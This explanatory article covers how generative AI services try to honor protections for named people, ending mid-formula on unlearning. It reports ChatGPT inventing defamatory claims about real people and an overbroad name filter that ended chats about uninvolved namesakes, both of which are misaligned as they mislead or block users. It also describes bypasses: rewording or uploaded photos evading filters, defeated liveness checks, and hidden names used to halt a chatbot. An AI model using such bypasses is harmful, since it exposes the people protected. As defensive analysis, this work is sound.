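# How reliably generative models can honor protections for specific named people

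## What it means to protect one person from a generative model

A generative model produces text, images, sound or video using patterns extracted from a very large collection of examples, including photographs of real people, recordings of their voices and writing about their lives. Many models can therefore draw a recognizable picture of a particular person, imitate her speech or make statements about her, whether or not she agreed. Some people ask the companies that run these models to stop this, and some companies promise to. A protected person is someone whose name, face, voice or personal facts a company has promised not to use, or to use only with consent. To keep that promise, the company has to recognize every request that involves her, however the user refers to her, without interfering with other requests.

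Suppose a company that offers an image service has made such a promise to Marta Kessling, a councillor in a fictional harbor town. A user wants a fake photograph of her taking a bribe. He can type her name. He can also describe her indirectly, without her name, by her office, her looks and the vote that made her notorious in town. Or he can upload a snapshot of her and ask the service to change the scene around her.

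The obvious defense is a name filter, which blocks any request or answer that contains a listed name. It works when the user types Kessling's name. It can miss the description, which contains nothing on the list, and the snapshot, because the image alone identifies Kessling and the accompanying text may be innocuous.

The requests also differ in where the likeness comes from. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) uses the term "indexical sufficiency" for a model's capacity to produce a specific person's likeness from its training alone. A user of such a model needs to give only the person's name. A model without this capacity can gain it through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of pictures of the person. If the user supplies a photograph, the model can produce a likeness even if its training data included nothing about the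 person.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures of a person a model must be trained on before it imitates their face. They counted people's pictures in the training data of three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. Imitation began at between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and on whether the people were politicians or celebrities. The estimate compares different people with different counts, because retraining a model for every count would cost too much, and it may not hold for newer models. The basic pattern appears in later work, however. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, gave four image models the names of 1,269 public figures and slightly altered versions of the same names. "Jodie Foster"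 produced the actress, while "Jolie Fuster" produced a plausible stranger. Fame predicted resemblance only moderately, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53.

An image model given only the name of a small-town councillor like Kessling would probably return an invented woman, so the main danger is that someone uploads a photo of her. People like her are common targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 sexual fakes from one 4chan board and classed 55.8 percent as depicting non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. Part of that increase must come from the choice of site, since a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets. Text poses a different risk, because a language model with no information about Kessling can still produce a confident false statement about her.

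### From a request to an output

A language model splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic process doesn't involve looking up a record on Kessling. Whatever the model learned about her in training is spread across its weights, which are billions of numbers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, notes that developers can suppress an answer by changing the input, the intermediate numbers the model computes, or the scores from which it picks the next token.

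Most of the image models in this research are diffusion models. In training, the developer mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* shrinks step by step from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the model learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while a numerical encoding of the user's text steers the result. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* that editing can use the same process with a different starting point. The system works out the noise from which the model would rebuild the uploaded photograph and begins there, so the face comes from the photograph rather than the text.

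The numerical encoding of the text is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, face or voice so that similar items get similar numbers. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, this is (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The actress Thandiwe Newton also appears in captions as Thandie Newton, and Verma and colleagues found a similarity of 0.96 between the two spellings inside the image model. A filter that compares letters exactly would treat the spellings as different strings, even though the model represents them as nearly the same name.

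Face embeddings work the same way with photographs. A company can store one for Kessling, compare new pictures against it, and declare a match when the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. The accuracy of the matching depends on the program that computes the embeddings. Verma and colleagues dropped one well-known face program after it performed poorly at telling apart individuals in certain demographic groups.

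### Where a protection can act

A developer's earliest chance to protect Kessling is before training, by deleting pictures of her and pages about her. This doesn't require guessing how users will phrase their requests, but the material is hard to find. A search of one training collection for Thandiwe Newton found 172 pictures, and a search for the other spelling of her name found 12,177 more. Many captions don't include names at all. It is also unclear what to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a person's request should extend to family photographs, or to pictures in which she stands in the background.

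Even thorough deletion of training data guarantees little about a model's output. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because those pictures included visitors' own snapshots of the character. A model can also reveal something private about a person that no training document contained, if a user supplies a few public facts about her and the model combines them with patterns from people who resemble her.

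After training, a developer can alter the model's weights, which is called concept erasure in image and video models and unlearning in language models. The change stays with the model wherever it runs. But no single weight corresponds to Kessling, so the developer has to estimate which ones to change, often starting from her name. Das and colleagues applied three erasure methods to an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then had it reconstruct pictures of six public figures with an empty text prompt. The reconstructed faces were almost unchanged, and a program that identifies celebrities still recognized them more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the methods rely too heavily on the text. Because they tested reconstruction without an editing instruction, the experiment suggests that erasure may fail when someone uploads a photograph, but it doesn't directly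 measure how editing services perform.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can add checks around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical arrangement, with separate checks on the request, on the text and any uploaded picture together, and on the finished image before the user receives it.

A check on the prompt can catch a name with little computation, before the model has drawn anything, but whether a description will produce Kessling's face depends on what the model then does. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* that three services refused about 80 percent of requests that named a celebrity, character or logo, while the average refusal rate across fourteen models was 7 to 8 percent when the request only described one. A check on an uploaded picture has a face to work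 with but usually no name. Unless the company has a registry, a stored list of protected people with the names, faces or voices needed to recognize them, it can tell that the photograph shows a woman but not that she is Kessling.

A finished picture of Kessling shows her face however the user asked for it, so the output is the strongest single place for a face check. But as Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter can only block what it can identify, so the company has to keep information about the very person who asked to be left out. The picture also doesn't show whether Kessling consented, or whether the woman in it is her sister. Video adds sound, and the safety documentation for OpenAI's *Sora 2* lists checks on frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. A transcript records only the words, so on its own it cannot show that a voice imitates Kessling's. Checks at several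 points complement one another. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the prompt check and the image check each caught forbidden pictures that the other missed.

The last place to intervene is published media. Likeness detection scans media for an enrolled person's face or voice, usually after someone uploads it to a platform. This can find a fake from any model, including one that no company supervises, but it misses pictures that circulate privately and works only after the fake exists. Bariach and colleagues distinguish harms that arise when a fake spreads, such as political deception, from harms that some people suffer as soon as it exists, as with sexual images. Only earlier intervention can prevent the second kind.

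### Two errors and three conditions

A miss occurs when the system fails to stop an output that uses a protected person. A wrongful block occurs when the system stops a permitted output, such as a poster that another Marta Kessling wants for her bakery. Neither count means much alone, because a service could avoid every miss by refusing all requests, or every wrongful block by refusing none.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of both misses and wrongful blocks. In one set of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, Hoag and colleagues recorded 7 refusals and 19 recognizable likenesses. The other 30 pictures passed every filter but did not resemble him closely enough for the automatic detector, so they were not misses. Some refusals also block people who are trying to protect someone. *VisualErase* (2026) describes asking a commercial image service to make a photograph of Taylor Swift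 unrecognizable. The service rejected the finished image, then rejected a reworded request under its rule on public figures. Whether this counts as a wrongful block depends on the company's policy, but the request was to remove a likeness.

Both errors also vary with how people use the system, so a claim of reliability has to state the condition it covers:

- Ordinary requests come from users who ask plainly, most of whom have no interest in any protected person. Wrongful blocks matter most here because of the sheer number of requests.
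- Reworded requests aim at the same person through a nickname, another spelling or an indirect description.
- Edited images bring the person in through a photograph, which the user may have cropped, recolored or compressed before uploading it.

A protection can work under one condition and fail under another. The erasure methods that Das and colleagues examined had done well in earlier tests with text requests. A developer who published only those results would have misled readers, even though the results were accurate.

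### Person rules and content rules

Most safety rules for generative models forbid a kind of content, no matter who appears in it. A person rule forbids any use of a particular individual, so a flattering picture of Kessling opening a library would break it without breaking a content rule. Only a content rule can forbid a nude picture of a woman who does not exist. Companies use both kinds of rule. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, described an opt-out list, which allows use of a person until they object, alongside general rules on minors and hate symbols.

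A content rule needs no registry and covers people who have never heard of the service, but a person rule needs a way to recognize Kessling, a way to confirm that she made the request for protection, and a way to allow images she wants, such as a campaign poster of herself. Good results on content rules are therefore weak evidence about person rules. The main categories in the test results for OpenAI's Images 2.5 cover subjects such as sexual content, hate and violence. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall into a mixed "other" category with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, so readers cannot tell how often the system would fail one named person.

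### Models that anyone can download

Checks on prompts, uploads and outputs work only if the request passes through computers that the company controls. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. Filters are software separate from the model, so whoever runs it can leave them out. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that minor code changes are enough to disable built-in filters. Downloadable models often have no filters to disable, and the three in Hoag and colleagues' test refused no requests.

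Omitting a person from the training data is not enough to protect her, because a user can add her back by fine-tuning. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concludes that such filtering gives limited protection when the weights stay private and none when they are public. This difference matters because downloadable models accounted for much of the collection that Cui and colleagues studied. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for more than 40 percent of the images, and Wan for about two thirds of the videos.

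*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls openly available weights a key driver of sexual fakes but declines to call them harmful on balance, because they support independent safety research and keep the technology from concentrating in a few companies. It argues for reducing the harm without prohibiting powerful open models. One line of work tries to build protection into the weights that works together with cloaking, which means altering a photograph almost invisibly before sharing it so that models cannot easily copy or edit the person. According to *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), such a model would have to resist misuse of cloaked photographs, behave normally on all others, work with existing cloaking tools, and keep its protection when someone modifies the weights to remove it. The last requirement is the hardest to meet because the person who wants the fake has the weights and can modify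 them.

The company's promise to Kessling therefore covers only its own service. If a neighbor uses a downloaded model at home to make a picture of her, Kessling has to rely on protection that survives in the model's weights, on having cloaked her photographs before sharing them, or on someone detecting the picture once it reaches a platform.

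## Deciding who is protected and checking who asks

Before a company can build a filter for people like Marta Kessling, it has to decide whom to protect and from what. Those decisions determine which outputs count as misses. If a service allows pictures of anyone who has not objected, a fake photograph of Kessling opening a library counts as a miss only if the service makes it after receiving her objection.

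Lawmakers face the same choices. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which has not become law, addresses most of them in detail. It would give every individual the right to authorize "digital replicas" of themselves. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance.

### Opt-out or opt-in

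An opt-out rule allows pictures of anyone who has not objected. Users can make the many pictures that nobody would bother to license, such as a classroom scene with a head of state, and the company needs to recognize only the people who have objected. Joanne Jang makes a broader case for permissive defaults in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argues that companies seldom consider what is lost when they refuse requests, because nobody sees the ideas and interactions that never happened.

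Opt-out burdens the person who needs protection. Kessling has to know that the service exists, find out how to object, and do the same at every other company. She will probably start only after she sees the first fake. Sean Astin, president of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, called opt-in rules "the only way to do business."

Opt-in protects people who have never heard of the service, but it is harder to enforce. The company has to notice that a face belongs to a real person who has not agreed, and it has no picture of most such people. A realistic woman in a finished image could be Kessling or an invented person. One way around this is to refuse whole classes of requests. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it restricted uploads of any picture showing a photorealistic person. That would stop a snapshot of Kessling without anyone having to identify her, but it would also stop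 a user from animating a picture of his grandmother with her consent.

### Public figures or everyone

One reason to give public figures less protection than other people is that voters have an interest in mocking and criticizing politicians. But there are also reasons to give them more. Image models can already reproduce famous faces, and a convincing fake of a president can mislead far more people than a fake of a private citizen. Jang wrote that OpenAI wanted one policy for people of every status and did not want to judge who was "important enough" for special treatment.

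Deciding whether someone like Kessling is a public figure is awkward. Everyone in her town knows her, but a company that compiled a list of public figures from encyclopedias would leave her out. A rule that protects everyone avoids this decision, but the company then has to recognize far more people.

The U.S. Senate bill covers every human being, living or dead, but one of its exceptions depends partly on fame. Suppose a model invents a woman who happens to look like Kessling, and a user publishes the picture. The user would not be liable if the resemblance was purely coincidental and Kessling either had no public recognition or had a likeness with no commercial value. A film star could still sue over a coincidental resemblance because she is publicly recognized and her likeness has commercial value.

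### The living or also the dead

A dead person cannot consent or object, so someone else has to decide. Families have an obvious interest. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams publicly asked fans to stop sending her AI videos of her father. But the dead are also the subject of history, and heirs may want to suppress a portrayal because it is accurate and unflattering.

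Under the Senate bill, the right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they show active, authorized public use of the person's voice or appearance during the last two years of the current period. Continued sales of a recording or film in which the person is identifiable count as public use, so a popular singer's estate could renew easily. Kessling's heirs would probably lose the right after ten years.

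### All depictions or only harmful ones

A ban on every depiction is easier to check because it only requires matching Kessling's face. It also blocks pictures that nobody, including Kessling, would object to. A ban on harmful depictions allows those pictures, but someone has to judge harm, which may not be clear from the picture alone. An image of Kessling shaking hands with a property developer looks innocent, but somebody could post it as proof of a secret meeting.

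A company can also let people set some of the limits on their own likeness, since someone who consents to one video may not consent to all of them. In its final months, Sora let people who had enrolled their likeness turn on stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), these covered major changes to their appearance and embarrassing situations, among other things.

Parody and news are the hardest uses to classify. The U.S. Senate bill exempts replicas in genuine news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentary and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit material.

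A court can apply such tests because it sees where and how the picture was published, but a generator has to respond before publication. The user who asks for a picture of Kessling stuffing banknotes into her coat may be a satirist or a rival candidate, and the same picture can be parody on a humor site and a smear in a neighborhood group chat. A company that promises to permit parody must either guess the user's purpose from the request or allow the picture and rely on someone to act after publication.

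### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has tried both defaults. In March 2025 it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT with an opt-out list instead of a general ban on public figures. Jang wrote that the list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models." It is unclear whether that included people like Kessling, whom a model could probably depict only from an uploaded photograph. Jang also did not explain in the post how people would prove their identity or what the system would do with a request involving someone on the list.

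Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (September 30, 2025), Sora at launch would not make videos of public figures from text, and it would block videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameos. Cameos let users enroll their own likeness and choose who could use it. The card gives no failure rate for these rules; its test scores cover categories such as nudity and violence.

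The rules failed visibly within weeks. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users were generating his likeness without permission and contacted SAG-AFTRA. Users also made videos of dead celebrities, including one of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store. The system card made no exception for the dead, so either the filters did not work or OpenAI was applying a looser rule to historical figures than the card suggested.

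King's estate complained, and OpenAI paused depictions of him. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported their joint statement. OpenAI maintained that depicting historical figures involved free-speech interests, but it agreed that estates and authorized representatives could ask it to stop using a likeness. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer, replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech." She pointed out that many states let estates control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years. The statement did not specify who counted as a historical figure or whether every family would have to apply separately.

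Later that month OpenAI, Cranston and SAG-AFTRA issued their own statement, in which OpenAI promised stronger safeguards against copying the voice or likeness of people who had not opted in. Sora's launch rules had already required consent from living people, so this was not a switch from opt-out to opt-in. OpenAI conceded that it had not enforced those rules well enough.

Press accounts of these weeks often run together three kinds of permission:

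- **Living people.** Sora was supposed to block them unless they agreed, which is opt-in.
- **Dead people.** OpenAI allowed depictions of historical figures until an estate objected, which is opt-out. Biometric Update describes OpenAI as allowing them "if estates are in agreement," which sounds like opt-in and would be a much stricter rule.
- **Copyrighted characters.** The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, complained that users were copying its members' films and characters. Here the copyright owner decides, and Disney later made a deal to bring its characters to Sora.

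One video can require more than one permission. A clip of Walter White, the chemistry teacher Cranston played in *Breaking Bad*, uses a character that a studio controls and a face that belongs to Cranston. Licensing the character from the studio would not by itself secure Cranston's consent. Talent agencies added to the confusion by announcing that they had opted their clients out of Sora, which the launch rules should have made unnecessary for a living client's face. Creative Artists Agency, one of the firms, complained of risks to clients "and their intellectual property" together.

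By March 23, 2026, OpenAI had relaxed the rule on uploads. Users could animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed, and this attestation served as the evidence of consent. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to those made with enrolled likenesses, and it still tried to block public figures who had not enrolled.

The next day OpenAI announced it was closing the app, and Sora became unavailable on April 26. AP (2026) observed that the company had cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and the actors' union. Without a union to call, as Cranston had, someone in Kessling's position would have had to discover the video and report it herself.

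### Checking who asks

These policies all depend on knowing that a request for protection or a grant of consent comes from the right person. Sora's enrollment relied on a liveness check, which tests whether a living person, rather than a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera. Such checks commonly ask the user to move or speak in ways that are hard to prepare in advance. Sora scanned the user's face during the check and used the result both to generate videos and to confirm consent.

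A liveness check connects a face to an account, but it does not establish that the face belongs to someone named Marta Kessling, which a company needs to know before it puts her name in a filter. An identity document can supply the name, and comparing its photograph with a live video helps show that the document belongs to the applicant. YouTube asks creators for both when they enroll in its likeness detection. The company also has to record which Marta Kessling it is protecting, since the woman of that name who owns the bakery has a genuine identity document too.

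Agents and heirs need a different check, because their own faces and documents don't show that they have authority to act for someone else. A company could ask an agent for a signed authorization and confirm it with the client, or ask an heir for estate papers. Under the U.S. Senate bill, an agent who demands that a platform remove a fake only has to declare under penalty of perjury that he has authority to act. The penalty for a knowingly false notice is at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider the claim in good faith is treated as having known it was false. These penalties may deter a talent agency or a law firm, but they are unlikely to deter an anonymous impostor in another country.

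Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, claimed to have beaten Sora's enrollment check within 24 hours of the app's release. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company's researchers impersonated executives and entertainers using public footage from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with every person they tried. Its chief executive said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening the check.

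Reality Defender profits when people distrust such checks, and the account does not give the number of people the company impersonated, so the result cannot serve as a failure rate. Still, in its reply, OpenAI disputed how easy the attack was but did not deny that it had worked. The targets also appeared in plenty of public footage, so Kessling might be harder to impersonate than a chief executive, although council meetings are often on video.

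An impostor who passes an opt-in check does more damage than a user who gets one request past a filter. If an impostor enrolls Kessling, the system has a record that she agreed, so a later check that correctly recognizes her face will let the video through. Sora's safeguards for enrolled people would have made this worse, because they gave control to the account that enrolled the likeness. That account could see every video made with the likeness, including other users' drafts, and could delete videos or withdraw access. An impostor who enrolled Kessling would have had all of these controls.

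Impostors can also abuse an opt-out list. A rival could register Kessling to stop her supporters from making campaign posters. Somebody could also submit her name with another woman's photographs, and the company would block the other woman's pictures while missing Kessling's. A company can reduce these risks by contacting the person through an address it found independently and by giving her a way to challenge an enrollment she did not make. But each extra step discourages some genuine applicants, especially those who applied because they wanted fewer people to hold their data.

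Fred Heiding of Harvard told Ostrovsky that platforms such as Sora should also require users to provide verified identification, so that the authorities could trace abuse. He acknowledged that people who value anonymity would lose it. Verification would help Kessling find out who made a fake, but it would not establish that she had consented to it.

### What the American and Danish bills would require

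The NO FAKES Act would require little of a company that runs a general-purpose model. The company would be liable for offering its product only if it designed the product primarily to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, if the product had little other commercial purpose, or if the company marketed it for that use. A company offering an app built to imitate one named singer would be liable, but one offering a general image service apparently would not, even if some of its users made fakes of Kessling.

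The U.S. Senate bill therefore does not require such a company to keep a registry, filter names or compare faces, and it imposes no general duty to monitor. OpenAI described its October 2025 rules for Sora as in line with the bill's principles, but those rules went well beyond the bill's text in how they controlled generation.

Most of the burden would fall on people who publish replicas and on platforms that host them. A platform would have to remove an unauthorized replica after a valid notice, and services of any size that mainly share user uploads with the public would also have to remove later copies of the same file. A company that attached a public feed to its generator, as OpenAI did with Sora, might take on these duties in addition to its position as a model provider. An individual who published a fake would owe at least $5,000 per work, even if they labeled the fake as AI-generated.

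Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress despite its exemptions. This argument has some force because a platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, whereas removing a legitimate parody would usually cost it very little.

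The sponsors did add a way to contest removals. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an analysis by the American law firm Manatt, calls this the most significant change in the 2026 version. The person who posted the material has to sign a request before a notary, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and supply contact details. If the platform decides to restore the material, it sends a copy of the request to whoever complained, and restoration takes at least 14 days. A satirist who mocked Kessling anonymously would therefore have to give her his address to get the picture restored.

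Senators introduced the bill on May 20, 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Senator Blackburn's office). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, it would take effect 180 days later.

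In 2025 the Danish Ministry of Culture published an agreement among nine parties to amend the copyright act so that it protects everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, with a separate protection for performing artists. According to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a summary by the law firm Lindahl, the draft that followed would let courts order the removal or destruction of an imitation, but the injured person would have to bring a civil case, and the act's criminal penalties would not apply.

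That draft did not become law on schedule. Versions of it had starting dates of March 31 and July 1, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* records that the Commission gave its opinion in February. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a new bill. Someone had once turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the bill was meant to make large technology companies remove illegal deepfakes quickly, and that Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

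The Danish law's effect on model providers depends largely on whether it ends up covering the making of an imitation or only the sharing of one. The News International describes a ban on "digital copying and sharing," which could cover generation. The 2025 agreement and B.T.'s report both concern sharing. Under a rule of that kind, a service that returned a picture of Kessling to a single user would probably have done nothing unlawful until the user posted it. Both countries' bills deal with imitations of a person's appearance or voice, so neither would help Kessling if a chatbot wrote that she had taken a bribe.

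## Stopping a chatbot from making claims about a person

In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned from members of the public that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had falsely named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a banknote company tied to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who alerted the authorities and was never charged (Fortune, 2023).

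Hood threatened to sue for defamation. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The filter covered much more than those statements, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT could not finish an answer that contained "Brian Hood."

### The names that ended a chat

Few people noticed until late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever the name David Mayer came up. They soon found that the names of Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. ChatGPT displayed an error message, "I'm unable to produce a response," and ended the chat.

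Ars Technica describes a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user received it. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reported that ChatGPT began an answer and then deleted everything it had written. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that typing a listed name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, and that disguising the spelling of Mayer's name made no difference. An output filter could explain both results, because a model normally repeats the name of the person it is asked about. The reports do not rule out a second check on the prompt.

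The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, and in its testing site for developers. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the filter was part of the ChatGPT application, not the model, so requests sent to the model by other routes bypassed it. If so, an app built on the API could still have repeated the bribery claim about Hood.

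OpenAI never explained why it had listed the other people. Hood's case is the best documented, because he threatened legal action and OpenAI promised a filter. Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, complained publicly in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual-harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. That complaint could plausibly explain why OpenAI listed him, but Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer, had posted about using European privacy law to get ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no known complaint, and nobody has established why David Faber was on the list.

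Complaining did not reliably get a person's name blocked, either. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 over false claims about him, but his name caused no error when Ars Technica tested it. Benj Edwards, the article's author, defended his explanation for the blocks by pointing out that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. That is weak evidence about why Zittrain's and Faber's names were blocked, since companies often decline to comment.

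OpenAI did explain why ChatGPT would not say "David Mayer." It first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT could say the name again within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still produced errors, and it is unclear whether they do today.

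### What a blocked name costs everyone else

The block on David Mayer affected everyone with that name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it.

The filter also applied regardless of what an answer claimed. A chat would end whether the answer identified Hood as a whistleblower or called him a criminal, and a student could not get help with an essay on Zittrain's books if the answer had to name him.

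Anyone who knew the list could use it against other people. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a listed name in barely legible type inside a picture of a math equation would stop ChatGPT. A user who was sent such a picture might not know why ChatGPT had stopped. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could also keep ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a listed name on it.

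Suppose a company puts Councillor Kessling's name in such a filter, and 200 other women are named Marta Kessling. If each of them comes up in one chat a month and the councillor, who is better known, comes up in 100, the filter stops 300 chats a month, and two thirds are about other women. The councillor would have to come up 200 times as often as the average namesake for half the blocked chats to be about her. If the company promised to stop only false claims, and ten of the 100 answers about her would have been false, the other 90 blocks are also wrongful.

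### Working out which person a name refers to

Entity linking uses the surrounding text to decide which person a name refers to, whereas exact matching compares only strings of letters. A typical system finds the name, retrieves records of people who have it, and scores how well each record fits the context, often by comparing embeddings. It then chooses the best match, or none if every score is low. For example, "Kessling" near "council vote" points to the councillor, while the same name near "sourdough" points to the woman who owns the bakery.

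A linker that decides correctly in 95 percent of chats, whether they concern the councillor or a namesake, would stop 95 of the 100 chats above about the councillor. It would wrongly stop 10 of the 200 about other women, instead of all 200. The gain is smaller for a less prominent person. If the councillor came up only once a month, the linker would still stop about ten chats about other women for every one about her.

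Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique. Researchers usually do this by adding facts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), which measures what a model associates with a named person, puts up to four facts from the public database Wikidata before its test sentences. This works for people who have a Wikidata entry, but most of the 200 namesakes would not have one. To create records for them, the company would have to collect information about women who had never asked it for anything. It could store a record for the councillor alone, but then the linker might match her to a chat about a Marta Kessling on another town's council, because it would have no better candidate.

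Many questions about a person give only a name. Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI unblocked the name David Mayer, ChatGPT answered such a question by saying that the name could refer to several people and asking for more details. This seems a better default than an error message, and it avoids inventing a biography.

False answers are harder to link to a person than true ones because they may not fit the person's record. An accurate record of Hood would describe him as a whistleblower, but ChatGPT described him as a convicted man. The name and employer matched, which might have been enough to link the answer to him, but a wholly invented story might match only the name. Even perfect linking would not show whether a claim was true, so the company would also need to check the claim against a reliable source.

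### Training a model to forget someone

Unlearning is meant to remove information about a person from the model's weights, which a filter leaves unchanged. Retraining the model without the material that contains this information would be the most thorough approach, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the energy alone can cost several million dollars. Developers therefore modify the finished model and try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on that material.

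The developer first assembles a forget set of examples that the model should stop reproducing. For Kessling, these might be questions about her home address, paired with the answers. The developer must separately find out what the model has stored. *What Should LLMs Forget?* compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement about a person with the probability it assigns to the same statement with other values filled in. If the model assigns a much higher probability to Kessling's real birthplace than to a hundred alternatives, it has probably stored that fact.

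Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, instead had the model write texts about the person and used those as the forget set. This avoids searching the training data and handling private documents again. The method will probably work better for celebrities than for Kessling. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports that researchers can often extract many facts about famous people from a model, but only a few loosely connected ones about invented authors added through fine-tuning.

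The developer also assembles a retain set of questions whose answers should stay the same. Here, they might cover the town, the other councillors and the other people named Marta Kessling.

The simplest training method is gradient ascent. A model's loss on a text is high when the model gives that text a low probability:

loss = −[log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …]

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on the forget set, so that Kessling's address becomes less and less probable. When the developer also uses a retain set, training minimizes

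total = −(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set)

where λ sets how much the retained examples count. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe many unlearning methods as variations on this scheme.

The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can wreck the rest of the model. *Opt-Out* (2024) measured the damage in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before unlearning, the model scored 51.2 on knowledge it was supposed to keep. It scored 0.0 after one version of gradient ascent and 45.7 after another.

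Preference-based losses adapt a technique that developers use to make chatbots more helpful, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the better answer can be a refusal such as "I don't know," and the worse one is the personal detail. If *p* is a probability under the model in training and *p*₀ is the same probability under the original model, then

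loss = −log σ(β log[*p*(refusal) / *p*₀(refusal)] − β log[*p*(detail) / *p*₀(detail)])

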